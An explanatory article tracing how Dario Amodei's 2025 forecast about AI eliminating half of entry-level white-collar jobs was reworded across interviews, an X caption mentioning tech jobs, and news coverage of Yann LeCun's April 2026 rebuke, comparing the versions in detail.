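# How April 2026 coverage of Yann LeCun's rebuke restated Dario Amodei's job-loss forecast

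## What Amodei said, from May 2025 to January 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. On 18 April 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote on X that "Dario is wrong". LeCun was commenting on a clip of an interview, and the X user who wrote the clip's caption had added tech jobs to the forecast. Several news outlets then reported that Amodei expected half of all tech jobs to disappear.

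LeCun already distrusted Anthropic's warnings about AI when he responded to the one about jobs. Amodei had helped found the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he was vice president of research, over differences about AI safety. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had thwarted a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed US senator on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning regulation bent to an industry's own advantage. LeCun thought Anthropic was frightening people so that lawmakers would regulate open-source models, which anyone can download and run, out of existence.

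The clip came from an interview Amodei gave in 2025, according to 金融界's *AI业内人士交锋技术性失业，阿莫迪称50%白领岗位1-5年或被取代* (2026), a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site. Amodei gave several interviews that year. The wording of the forecast varied between them, and often a journalist stated it for him.

### The terms

A white-collar job is office or professional work, such as law, finance, consulting, administration or software. An entry-level job is one for people starting a career. Official statistics have no single category for entry-level jobs, so researchers usually use age instead. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and defined early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. Age is only a rough substitute for career stage. A 25-year-old programmer may be in her fourth year of work, while a man who retrains as a paralegal at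 40 holds an entry-level job but falls outside the age band.

"Tech job" is an even looser term. It can mean any job at a technology company, including recruiter or receptionist, or a computing job in any industry, such as programmer at a bank. Neither meaning depends on seniority, so tech jobs only partly overlap with entry-level white-collar jobs. A junior programmer's job is both, a senior programmer's is only a tech job, and a first-year law firm associate's is only an entry-level white-collar job.

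Reporting of Amodei's forecast uses both "twenty percent unemployment" and "twenty percent of people have no job", which are different quantities. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who are working or looking for work) that has no job. In a town of 1,000 adults where 600 work and 40 are looking, the rate is 40 out of 640, or about 6 percent, even though 400 adults have no job. If half of the 40 give up looking, the rate drops to about 3 percent, although nobody has found work.

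Indirect speech is a reporter's summary of what someone said, without quotation marks. The reporter is responsible for getting the gist right, but readers don't learn the speaker's exact words.

### The Axios interview

Amodei's forecast first appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 28 May 2025, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". Axios had interviewed Amodei, and wrote in the column's first bullet point that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". In the same sentence it added that AI could "spike" unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent, and it gave the period as one to five years.

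Axios reported all of that as indirect speech, attributed with the words "Amodei told us". He later used the 50 percent figure in his own writing, so there is little reason to doubt that the numbers are his. But "wipe out", "spike" and "could" may be his words or the reporters'. "Could" matters most because it is the only word that shows how sure he was, and he might have said "might" or "I'd guess" instead.

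The sentence also omits details that a forecaster would normally give. It doesn't state the starting number of entry-level jobs, or whether the losses are net of any new jobs. It also links the job losses to the unemployment only with "and". Presumably the losses cause the unemployment, but Axios doesn't say so explicitly. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, made the causal link explicit in Fortune the same day, and gave the period as "within five years". This small change keeps the outer limit but drops the possibility that it might all happen in a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Morris for the forecast and also write "within five years". Their citation makes this one of the few places where a reader can trace a particular wording from one text to the next.

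Axios quotes Amodei directly on unemployment further down the article. He imagines a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget is balanced, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios introduces this as "one very possible scenario" in his mind, and he attaches no date to it. Taken literally, the 20 percent isn't an unemployment rate, since 40 percent of adults in the town above have no job in ordinary times, but he surely meant people who want work and can't find it. It is the only figure for joblessness that Axios quotes from him directly, and it is the top of the 10-to-20 percent range.

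Axios mentions technology in its second bullet point, which reports Amodei's complaint that AI companies and government are "sugar-coating" the danger that jobs could disappear en masse in "technology, finance, law, consulting" and other office professions, "especially entry-level gigs". The list puts technology first but gives no separate share for it. The word "especially" implies that Amodei, as Axios summarised him, thought jobs above entry level were at some risk too. The "half" comes from the previous bullet point and covers only entry-level work. Someone who read the two bullet points quickly could conclude that half of the jobs in technology would go, a misreading with some basis in the text.

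The phrase "tech jobs" occurs once in the article, in a quote from Steve Bannon, an official in Donald Trump's first administration and now a podcaster. He told Axios that "administrative, managerial and tech jobs for people under 30" were going to be "eviscerated". He too was talking about young workers, though his age cutoff was five years higher than that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The article's claim about more experienced programmers comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer". The article's material about tech jobs and jobs above entry level therefore either comes from people other than Amodei or doesn't include a number.

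Axios also went further than Amodei. In a passage on how quickly companies would replace people with machines, it wrote that "tens of millions of jobs" could disappear in a very short time. It did not attribute this claim to anyone, and it immediately conceded that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed and that AI might do the same.

The article gives more detail on how the jobs would vanish. "Amodei and others" fear that business leaders will see the savings almost overnight. Companies would stop opening new posts, then stop filling vacated ones, and only then replace their remaining workers with AI agents, programs that carry out work on their own. The first two steps need no layoffs and would hit people looking for a first job hardest, which is one reason a forecast about AI and work would single out entry-level posts.

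Amodei sounds surer than "could" in some of the remarks Axios quotes. He said most people "are unaware that this is about to happen", and that the shift from AI that assists workers to AI that does the job itself would take "as little as a couple of years or less". He also imagined critics telling him that he was just hyping things up, and replied that they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That reply suggests he thinks the risk is large enough to prepare for, which he could believe while having a good deal of doubt about whether it will happen. Because the quotations vary in how certain he sounds, "could" is a fair enough summary of them.

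### CNN and Fox News

On Thursday 29 May 2025, the day after the Axios column, Amodei talked to Anderson Cooper on CNN. More of his own words are available from this interview, but none of the quotations CNN's reporters chose includes a share of jobs. He listed writing computer code among the skills that entry-level office work needs, along with summarising a document and turning a bunch of sources into a report. He said AI could do these and was "as good as a smart college student", according to Maruf in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*.

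Maruf credits the figure of half, and unemployment of "as much as 20%", to the Axios interview of the day before, as does Duffy, who wrote CNN's news report ahead of the broadcast. Both leave out the lower end of the range, 10 percent. Later in the report, Maruf repeats the forecast as something Amodei "predicts", without mentioning Axios, and gives the period as "the near future". On 30 May, CNN's Nightcap newsletter said that Amodei had "reiterated that claim" to Cooper (CNN, 2025). He may have, but in Maruf's and Duffy's reports the number appears only in the reporters' own words, and Maruf also writes that Amodei had no exact timeline for when these jobs become obsolete.

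In the same interview he also spoke about work beyond entry level. "AI is going to get better at what everyone does", he told Cooper, and he included himself and other chief executives. Maruf also paraphrases him as saying that eventually no one will be safe from automation. He gave no share of jobs or date for this broader forecast. Here, as in all his later statements, Amodei made a forecast with numbers about beginners and one without numbers about everybody.

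CNN's website also exaggerated the numbered forecast. On 29 May 2025, one day after the Axios column and almost eleven months before LeCun's post, its headline for a clip of the interview said AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs" (CNN, 2025). Omitting "half of" doubled the forecast. An editor was most likely shortening a long phrase, and the error shows how easily qualifiers can be lost even without hostility to Amodei.

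Amodei also gave an interview to Fox News, almost certainly some time before the Indian news agency ANI reported it. ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026), datelined 19 May 2026, presents his remarks as new, but the Miami Herald had already quoted the same answers alongside the Axios figures. The fullest version of ANI's report, on the site of the Indian broadcaster Public TV, gives no date for the interview.

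The content fits the spring of 2025 much better. On Fox, Amodei said that two years earlier AI had been at the level of a smart high school student and that it was now probably at the level of "a smart college student and reaching beyond that". He also compared AI to a college student on CNN on 29 May 2025. He told Fox that nobody could "stop the AI bus", and Duffy quotes him using the same metaphor. In both interviews he complained that legislators don't know what is coming and suggested a tax on AI companies. By January 2026 he was writing that AI might surpass everyone within a year or two, so it would be odd for him to return to the college student comparison four months later. Lichtenberg (2026) also reported in Fortune on 5 May 2026, two weeks before ANI's dispatch, that Amodei had changed his account of AI and jobs. All this is inference from the wording and can't establish the exact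 day, but the interview very probably belongs to the same round of appearances as the CNN one, in late May 2025 or soon after.

The date of this interview matters because Amodei himself names tech in it. He worries about "entry-level jobs in areas like finance, consulting, tech" and many other areas like them, which he sums up as "entry-level white-collar work". Tech is one of several fields he names, and he specifies entry-level work both before and after the list. He says the work will be "first augmented, but before long replaced by AI systems", but doesn't say what share of jobs this would affect. He calls the future hard to predict and then says that "we may indeed have a serious employment crisis".

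On Fox, Amodei was more cautious about timing than anywhere in the Axios column. He said only that he "would not be surprised" if big effects began to show in one to five years. This describes when large effects begin, whereas the Axios version gives the same period for half of the jobs to disappear. A clear start by 2030 would therefore be enough to fit the Fox wording, but the Axios wording would require the losses to be nearly complete by then. Since he probably gave both interviews within weeks of each other, it is hard to know which he meant, or whether he had drawn the distinction.

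The Miami Herald prints a shorter quotation from the same interview, "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems". Unless Amodei made the point twice, this is his long sentence without the worry and the augmentation, and with "will" added. The newspaper also lists the industries as finance, consulting, law and tech, one more than Public TV lists. Both changes are small, but they make Amodei sound firmer and tidier than he did in the interview.

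### How sure he was

In July 2025 the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz questioned Amodei about his expectation that powerful AI would arrive soon. By then interviewers were raising the figure of half with Amodei themselves, as Kantrowitz does in the transcript published by The Singju Post. Amodei said of the timeline, "I'm not sure", and added that prediction was very hard, "particularly on the societal side". He claimed some confidence about how fast the models would improve but much less about how fast society would react, including how employment would change.

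Two months later, at an Axios conference in Washington, he came closest to saying what kind of claim the forecast was. Shibu reports in *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup Says There’s a ‘Need to Warn the World’* that he said "you can't be sure" when something is growing exponentially and moving very quickly. He thought job displacement "likely enough to happen that we felt there was a need to warn". A person can reasonably warn the public of something with a 30 percent probability if it's bad enough, and Amodei doesn't say how likely something must be before he would warn of it, so even this remark, his most careful, can't be converted into odds.

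### 60 Minutes

On Sunday 16 November 2025, CBS broadcast an interview with Amodei on *60 Minutes*, again conducted by Anderson Cooper, who works for both networks. CBS News' written account, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, reports that Amodei "said he believes" that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and drive up unemployment. This is again indirect speech, and it omits the earlier figure of 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

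It's unclear from the written account whether Amodei or Cooper spoke the number on air. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, a hostile commentary in the libertarian magazine, describes Amodei as standing by his prediction, which it gives in quotation marks. The quoted sentence matches the first bullet point of the Axios column word for word, apart from a dash and the way the range is written. People don't usually repeat a journalist's summary of their views verbatim six months later, so the most likely explanation is that Cooper read the Axios sentence out and Amodei accepted it. Reason may also have taken the sentence straight from Axios. In either case, the words wouldn't be Amodei's, although he plainly didn't disown them.

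His own answer concerns particular professions. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes it at greatest length. The site is not an authority, but the second part of its quotation agrees with the one CBS printed. Amodei asks Cooper to look at "entry-level consultants, lawyers, financial professionals" and at white-collar service industries generally, and says that "AI models are already quite good at" much of what these people do. In the part that CBS also quotes, he says that "without intervention" it is "hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact there", and he worries that the impact will be broad and faster than with earlier technology.

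Amodei doesn't include programmers in that list or give a share of jobs, and "some significant job impact" is much vaguer than half. He also adds the condition "without intervention", so he is describing what happens if governments and companies do nothing. "Entry-level" comes directly before "consultants", but in context it clearly applies to the lawyers and financial professionals too. Someone who hears the clip without the question could think he means lawyers in general.

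Other outlets stated the forecast with more certainty after the broadcast. Quartz described him as arguing that AI "will erase half" of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It kept the group of workers, the share of jobs and the outer time limit, but dropped the uncertainty.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI. In it he gives the forecast in his own words, writing that he thinks AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He had made the same 50 percent claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026).

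The sentence is firmer than the May 2025 wording because "could" has become "will", but it is also softer because "wipe out" has become "disrupt". A disrupted job may still exist. If a junior accountant now checks what an AI writes instead of writing it herself, her job has been disrupted but she still has it. The sentence doesn't mention unemployment, and we can't tell from it whether Amodei meant to retreat from predicting elimination or just chose a looser verb.

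The forecast period also moved, though Amodei still gave it as one to five years. That range runs from May 2026 to May 2030 if counted from May 2025, and from January 2027 to January 2031 if counted from January 2026. Eight months is a small shift on that scale, but if someone keeps repeating the same range from a later date, the deadline never gets closer. Anyone who wants to score the forecast has to choose a starting date, and the date of the Axios column is the natural choice.

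The second half of the sentence goes beyond entry-level work. Amodei also says that in one or two years there may be AI "more capable than everyone", which would include senior engineers and law firm partners. Elsewhere he writes that if the exponential progress of recent years continues, which he grants isn't certain, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He had voiced the same idea on CNN, but without a date.

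This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, however, and Amodei doesn't say what share of jobs it would displace. Kahn asks why human-level AI would displace only half of entry-level workers, and take up to five years to do it. The two forecasts are consistent only if years can pass between AI becoming able to do a job and employers handing it over. Without that delay, the essay seems to imply that nearly all office jobs, including tech jobs at every level, will go within a couple of years. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion, but a reader who assumes that capability leads immediately to layoffs could attribute it to him, and it is a far larger forecast than any he gave.

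The table sets out his main statements in order, with the Fox interview at its likely place.

| Occasion | Jobs | Share | Period | How certain | Who supplied the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 28 May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar | Half; unemployment of 10–20% | One to five years | "could" | Axios, summarising Amodei |
| CNN, 29 May 2025, in Maruf | Entry-level white-collar; eventually everyone | Half; unemployment up to 20% | One to five years in Maruf's summary; no exact timeline from Amodei | "could" | Maruf, crediting Axios |
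| Fox News, probably spring 2025, in Public TV | Entry-level work in "finance, consulting, tech" and similar fields | None | Big effects start in one to five years | "I worry"; "hard to predict" | Nobody |
| 60 Minutes, 16 November 2025, in CBS News | Entry-level white-collar | Half; unemployment without a figure | Next five years | "could"; job impact "without intervention" | Unconfirmed, probably Cooper |
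| Essay, 26 January 2026, in Axios | Entry-level white-collar | 50% | 1–5 years | "will disrupt" | Amodei |

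## The X post that named tech jobs, and LeCun's reply

By mid-April 2026, three months after Amodei's essay, a harsher version of his forecast was circulating on X. Damian Player, the chief executive of Agent Integrator, wrote that "50% of all entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would be "completely wiped out within the next 1–5 years". Ganguly quotes Player's post at some length in *50% of all entry-level Lawyers, Consultants, and Finance Professionals*.

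Player called the forecast "f***ing insane", but he admired Amodei for stating in public what "most C-suites only say behind closed doors" (C-suites are companies' top executives). He advised people to pick an industry, learn how its work gets done and become the "AI guy" its companies need. He thought they didn't need a degree if they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and enough hunger to learn a business better than anyone else. Judging by its name, his company may well sell this kind of help. An alarming forecast supports such advice, though nothing shows that Player made this one more alarming on purpose.

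The sentence is Player's paraphrase and doesn't appear in any of Amodei's printed answers. But the headline of Ganguly's article puts it in quotation marks and credits it to "Anthropic CEO".

### What Player's sentence changed

The sentence Axios printed in May 2025 said AI "could wipe out" half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Player changed "could" to "will", as Quartz had in November. Amodei had used "will" himself in January 2026, but about disrupting jobs, which is a milder outcome. Player's version combined "wipe out" from 2025 with "will" from 2026.

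Player's post also includes the word "completely", which rules out jobs that AI changes without ending them. The word doesn't affect the number, since a job that no longer exists is already completely gone. It also makes most people think of mass layoffs, which were only the last step in the process Axios described, after companies had stopped opening new positions and filling vacated ones.

The sentence omits the unemployment forecast of 10 to 20 percent in the same one to five years. Lack of room doesn't fully explain the omission, since *AI could wipe out “HALF” of all entry-level white-collar jobs?* (2025), an 85-second November video by This Week in Startups about the *60 Minutes* interview, included the full range in its short description. Without the forecast, Player's version is about three professions and makes no claim about the economy as a whole.

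Player made the forecast more certain and more violent than the Axios version, but he also narrowed it. Entry-level white-collar work includes junior administrators, marketers and programmers, and he left them all out. If half of the beginners in law, consulting and finance lost their jobs and no one else did, his sentence would be true and the Axios sentence would be false.

### Tech jobs at the head of the list

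MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, a news item about LeCun's posts, has nearly the same sentence, with tech jobs at the front of the list. According to the magazine, Amodei told Fox News that "50% of all tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals" would disappear within one to five years. The magazine puts the whole sentence, including the phrase "completely wiped out", in quotation marks as Amodei's own words.

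He almost certainly never said it. If you insert "tech jobs" and a comma after "all" in the headline of Ganguly's article, you get the magazine's sentence, except for some capital letters. Two people summarising an interview separately wouldn't produce such a match. Either one text is based on the other, or both are based on an earlier post.

It is harder to tell which wording came first. "Tech jobs" looks like a later addition, because the other items in the list are people (lawyers, consultants and finance professionals), not jobs. Someone writing the whole list at once would more likely have put "tech workers". But Player or Ganguly could also have shortened a longer sentence that already included tech jobs.

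Both Amodei, on Fox News, and the Axios column had named technology among the threatened fields, so someone condensing the forecast from memory could easily have applied its figure of half to tech jobs by mistake. That is a guess, and someone may equally have added tech jobs because many people on X work in tech.

None of the outlets that quote LeCun prints the post he was commenting on or names its author, so it is an inference that the caption above the clip included tech jobs. The order of the professions supports this inference. The Times of India's *Godfather of AI and Meta's most popular ex-employee Yann LeCun* lists the threatened fields as tech, law, consulting and finance, the same order as in the magazine's sentence. Telecomlive's *Why Yann LeCun says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei knows nothing about the impact* also uses this order, though it is a short digest and may just be following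 The Times of India. Amodei's own lists are in different orders. He started with finance on Fox News and with consultants on *60 Minutes*, and the list in Axios is technology, finance, law and consulting.

Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* (2026), which was online by early afternoon on 19 April, Indian time, also opens with the claim about half of all tech jobs. The simplest explanation is that the reporters and LeCun had all read the same caption. Player may have written the caption, if he posted more than one version, but no report connects him with LeCun, and Ganguly doesn't mention LeCun.

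### Two ways to read the sentence

"All tech jobs" is a complete item in the list. "Entry-level" comes after it and applies to the lawyers and, by ordinary English usage, to the consultants and finance professionals. On this literal reading, the all-tech-jobs version of the forecast, half of all tech jobs disappear, including senior ones, along with half of the entry-level jobs in the other three professions.

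A more charitable reader would apply "entry-level" to the tech jobs too, so that only beginners are at risk in all four fields. The Times of India did so when it reported that AI could wipe out up to half of "all entry-level tech, law, consulting and finance jobs". The grammar doesn't favor this reading, because an adjective doesn't normally modify an earlier noun on the other side of a comma. But anyone who already knew Amodei's forecast would expect the sentence to mean this, and it agrees with what he said on Fox News about entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and tech.

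The difference is large in any workplace where most people aren't beginners. For a software team of ten with two beginners, the literal reading means losing five jobs and the charitable one means losing one.

The caption can also be misread. A hurried reader could apply "50% of" only to the tech jobs and conclude that all entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals would lose their jobs. The word "completely" makes this mistake more likely. None of the outlets above made it, but it would double the forecast for those three professions, as CNN's website had done for all entry-level office work in May 2025.

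We can't tell how LeCun read the caption. He had been disputing Anthropic's warnings for months and may have known the original forecast well enough to recognize that the caption misstated it. He may also have accepted the caption as accurate, or paid no attention to the share.

### Which interview the clip showed

LeCun's posts don't mention a video. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that when he criticised Amodei, a user pointed out that he was reacting to a six-month-old clip, so the post he was commenting on must have included one. The Chinese finance site 金融界 dates the interview to 2025, which rules out Amodei's appearance at Davos in January 2026. There is real evidence for both the Fox News interview, probably from late spring 2025, and the *60 Minutes* interview of 16 November 2025.

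MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is the only outlet to name a broadcaster, Fox News. If its reporter saw a Fox logo on the clip, that would confirm the source. But the magazine printed a caption as speech, so it may not have checked the video closely and could have taken the name from an article about Amodei.

Some other evidence also suggests that the clip came from the Fox interview. People were sharing that interview at about this time. The Miami Herald wrote about it in April 2026 and quoted a woman who had responded on X by asking how companies expected to have experienced people in five or ten years if they hired no juniors now. In May the news agency ANI reported the interview as if it were new. Amodei also named tech on Fox, which would explain why someone writing a caption for the clip thought of tech jobs.

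The clip's reported age suggests that it came from *60 Minutes*. That broadcast was 153 days old when LeCun posted, or about five months, which a person could easily round up to six. If the Fox interview took place in late May 2025, it was almost eleven months old, and "six months" would be far off. Both clues would fit a single clip if Fox had interviewed Amodei in October, but his comments there about AI's abilities fit the spring much better. The user may also have been counting from when he first saw the clip, since old interviews often resurface on X. Business Today says only that the interview was "older", so the six-month figure rests on one magazine's paraphrase of the user.

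The professions also point to *60 Minutes*. Amodei told Anderson Cooper to look at "entry-level consultants, lawyers, financial professionals". Player's list has the same three groups in a slightly different order. It also uses the word "professionals", which is hard to explain from the Fox answers, where Amodei talked about areas of work. The November clip from This Week in Startups also listed consulting, law and finance but not tech. This is good evidence about where the caption's wording came from, but weaker evidence about the video, because X users copy each other's captions and can easily put one above a different clip.

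The Times of India and Telecomlive both call the source a recent television interview but name no channel or date. Their reporters may have assumed the interview was recent because the post was. The description fits the Fox and CBS interviews equally well.

The caption's list of professions probably comes from *60 Minutes*, but the clip could be from either interview, and the evidence for one isn't much stronger than for the other.

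In the answers that reporters printed from the two interviews, Amodei gives no share of jobs. Cooper may have mentioned the figure of half in his question, but it would have applied to entry-level white-collar jobs. So unless the clip contained something that no reporter wrote down, the claim about half of all tech jobs was in the caption but not in the video. Nobody has reported whether LeCun played the video before answering.

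### What LeCun wrote

LeCun published his first post on 18 April 2026. The date comes from Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun's Labor Market Warning* (2026), a machine-written item stamped 9:07 PM with no time zone. The item is generally unreliable (it describes LeCun as still working at Meta), but its date agrees with Business Today's report from the next day.

LeCun began his post with "Dario is wrong" and wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". He told people not to listen to "him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", but to economists who had spent their careers studying it. He was referring to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two researchers whom journalists usually group with LeCun as the "godfathers of AI".

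LeCun recommended five people by name: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. Business Today's quotation stops before the names, but they were very likely in the first post. The Times of India and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East list all five in the same order, and Blockchain.News, which reported on the day of the post, names the first two. The outlets can't have taken their list from LeCun's reply two days later, because he put Acemoglu second there.

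Brynjolfsson co-wrote the payroll study of workers aged 22 to 25, which cites the version of Amodei's forecast that covers entry-level white-collar jobs. LeCun was therefore sending his readers to at least one economist who had already taken up the question of young office workers.

LeCun included himself among the people to ignore, so his post is an argument about expertise. It would apply equally to an AI researcher who predicted no job losses. LeCun wrote that Amodei was wrong about jobs but didn't state what Amodei had forecast.

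The user then objected that the clip was old. LeCun replied, "It’s still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." Business Today had reported this reply by 1:08 PM Indian time on 19 April, so he wrote it within about a day of the first post. "It" could mean the caption, what Amodei says in the clip, or his view of AI and work in general. LeCun could have responded to the objection by checking what Amodei actually said, but he didn't, presumably because he thought the claim was wrong at any date. "Destructive" and "dangerous" describe the forecast's effect on people who hear it, which LeCun had long complained about with Anthropic. Business Today also quotes his reaction to the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion."

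On 20 April, after somebody mentioned Hinton, LeCun (2026) replied to Rohan Paul's X account that he loved Geoff, but that Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He repeated that people shouldn't listen to AI scientists on labour economics, however brilliant, and "even less to AI CEOs", however successful. He then named the same five economists. It is odd that he ranked Hinton, a scientist, below Amodei, a chief executive, on knowledge of the subject, while saying that chief executives deserve less of a hearing than scientists. LeCun may have been thinking of what chief executives stand to gain, but he didn't say so. The post had about 103,000 views when someone saved a copy of the page.

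MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports several more replies without dating them, so it is unclear where they fall in the exchange. One user defended Amodei by citing Paul Krugman, the Nobel-winning economist who predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. LeCun answered that one laureate's mistake about one thing doesn't make all economists wrong. He also compared a tech chief executive's grasp of labour economics to what "the head of a Formula 1 racing team knows about thermodynamics". This is milder than "absolutely nothing", since someone who runs a racing team learns something about engines.

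His longest reply was to a user who argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace human agency. LeCun wrote that technology had historically made people more productive and gradually displaced or eliminated some professions, but had "never caused long-term mass unemployment". In his view, AI is "just another technological revolution", and people like Amodei are wrong to present it as fundamentally different. This is the only reply in which his reason concerns technology's effect on jobs rather than the speaker's trustworthiness.

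He wrote that "AI is a good scapegoat" for the layoffs companies had recently announced, and that uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. He acknowledged that technological progress causes "temporary shifts in some jobs" but repeated that it never causes mass unemployment in the long term.

None of these posts repeats a percentage, and LeCun doesn't mention "half", tech jobs, entry-level jobs or a period of one to five years. The caption, as the magazine printed it, doesn't mention long-term mass unemployment, the outcome he denies most firmly. He either remembered it from Amodei's earlier warnings or assumed that job losses on this scale would lead to it.

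LeCun did attack a specific number a couple of weeks later. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published on 4 May, he calls the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". Axios doesn't make clear whose idea that was. Twenty percent is the top of Amodei's range for unemployment, but losing 20 percent of all jobs matches neither his forecast about entry-level work nor the caption about tech jobs.

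## How news outlets worded the forecast after LeCun's reply

LeCun didn't state Amodei's forecast in his posts, so every reporter who wrote about them had to add it themselves. Some apparently used the caption above the clip, and others used what Amodei had been saying since May 2025. Their versions of the forecast range from the loss of half of all tech jobs to the loss of "several" entry-level ones.

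### The April reports

Business Today had the story online by 1:08 PM Indian time on 19 April. It said in the first sentence that LeCun had criticised Amodei for warning that AI "could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs", without giving a timeframe or mentioning seniority. In the eighth paragraph, it attributed a different forecast to Amodei, that "nearly 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" could go in one to five years, which is the Axios version with "nearly" added.

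The article doesn't connect the two claims. Someone who read all of it could reasonably conclude that Amodei had made one forecast about the tech industry and another about entry-level office workers, and that LeCun was answering the one about tech. The subheading above the accurate version of the forecast, "50% jobs at risk", doesn't specify which jobs.

Business Today also printed two much bigger claims. It quoted Amodei's January essay, in which he expects AI that can do "most or all jobs" in much less than five years, though this describes what AI will be able to do, not how many people will be out of work. It also quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who complained that Amodei thinks AI is so powerful that "everyone will lose their jobs".

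MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened its undated news item with Amodei's remarks on "AI reducing 50% of tech jobs". Two paragraphs later it printed the longer list, tech jobs followed by entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals, and said he had given it on Fox News. Unlike Business Today, the magazine never gave the entry-level white-collar version, so its readers could not compare the claim with it.

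Career Ahead Online's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction* gives only the short form of the forecast, saying Amodei suggested that AI "could lead to a 50% reduction in tech jobs". It doesn't mention entry-level work, other professions or a time frame. The headline also leaves out "tech", so its "50 percent job loss prediction" could refer to the whole economy. The full headline breaks off in the middle of a quotation, after the word "Destructive", so software may well have copied or shortened it. The article also calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, a post he had left, and credits him with the view that AI will bring new opportunities as it automates jobs, which isn't in any of his posts that other outlets quoted.

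Mint, an Indian business newspaper, ran an article under the same headline, and Career Ahead's text is probably a rewrite of it. Searches turn up Career Ahead's version but not Mint's article, so Mint's exact wording is uncertain. Mint may have given the entry-level version of the forecast later in the article, as Business Today did, and Career Ahead may have cut it.

Other Indian coverage limited the forecast to entry-level jobs. The Times of India put the predicted loss at up to half of "all entry-level tech, law, consulting and finance jobs". Telecomlive carries only the opening of a longer article, probably from The Indian Express, though it doesn't name the newspaper. According to that opening, AI could eliminate "several entry-level white-collar jobs" in the same four fields "and other sectors".

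Telecomlive's "several" is an odd word choice because it could mean several kinds of job or a handful of jobs, and neither is close to half. But the writer may have had a good reason to leave the figure out. Amodei's printed answers on Fox don't include a share of jobs, and he added "many, many other areas like that" to his list of fields. A reporter who had watched that interview and ignored the caption might have written a very similar sentence.

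*Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, a story from the financial site TheStreet that the Miami Herald published on 20 April, gave the most complete version of the forecast that week, though it didn't cover LeCun. According to the forecast, which the story credited to Axios, half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years and American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent.

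Two days later, Business Insider published an article about the doubts of Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists LeCun had recommended. MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026), a one-sentence notice of that article, gives Amodei's warning as "50% of entry level office jobs will be eliminated". "Office" is a fair substitute for "white-collar", but "will" makes the warning firmer than Axios had made it.

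| Outlet | Date (2026) | Jobs | Share | Period | Unemployment | Source given for Amodei's remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today, opening | 19 April | All tech jobs | Up to half | None | None | "Earlier remarks" |
| Business Today, eighth paragraph | 19 April | Entry-level white-collar | Nearly 50% | One to five years | None | None |
| Miami Herald | 20 April | Entry-level white-collar | Half | Within five years | 10–20% | Axios |
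| MIT, on Business Insider | 22 April | Entry-level office jobs | 50% | None | None | None |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, opening | Undated | Tech jobs | 50% | None | None | None |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, third paragraph | Undated | All tech jobs, plus entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals | 50% | One to five years | None | Fox News |
| Career Ahead Online | Undated | Tech jobs | 50% | None | None | None |
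| Telecomlive | Undated | Entry-level white-collar | "Several" | One to five years | None | A "recent TV interview" |

Only the Miami Herald gives Amodei's unemployment forecast. Leaving it out is awkward in the articles about LeCun, because he most firmly denied that technology causes long-term mass unemployment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes this denial but doesn't mention that Amodei had made a forecast about unemployment.

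Some outlets also made the forecast vaguer. Axios had expressed Amodei's doubt with "could" and left the figure at half. Business Today and The Times of India kept "could" and added a second hedge, "up to". Read strictly, "could eliminate up to half" is consistent with AI eliminating no jobs.

### How "all tech jobs" spread

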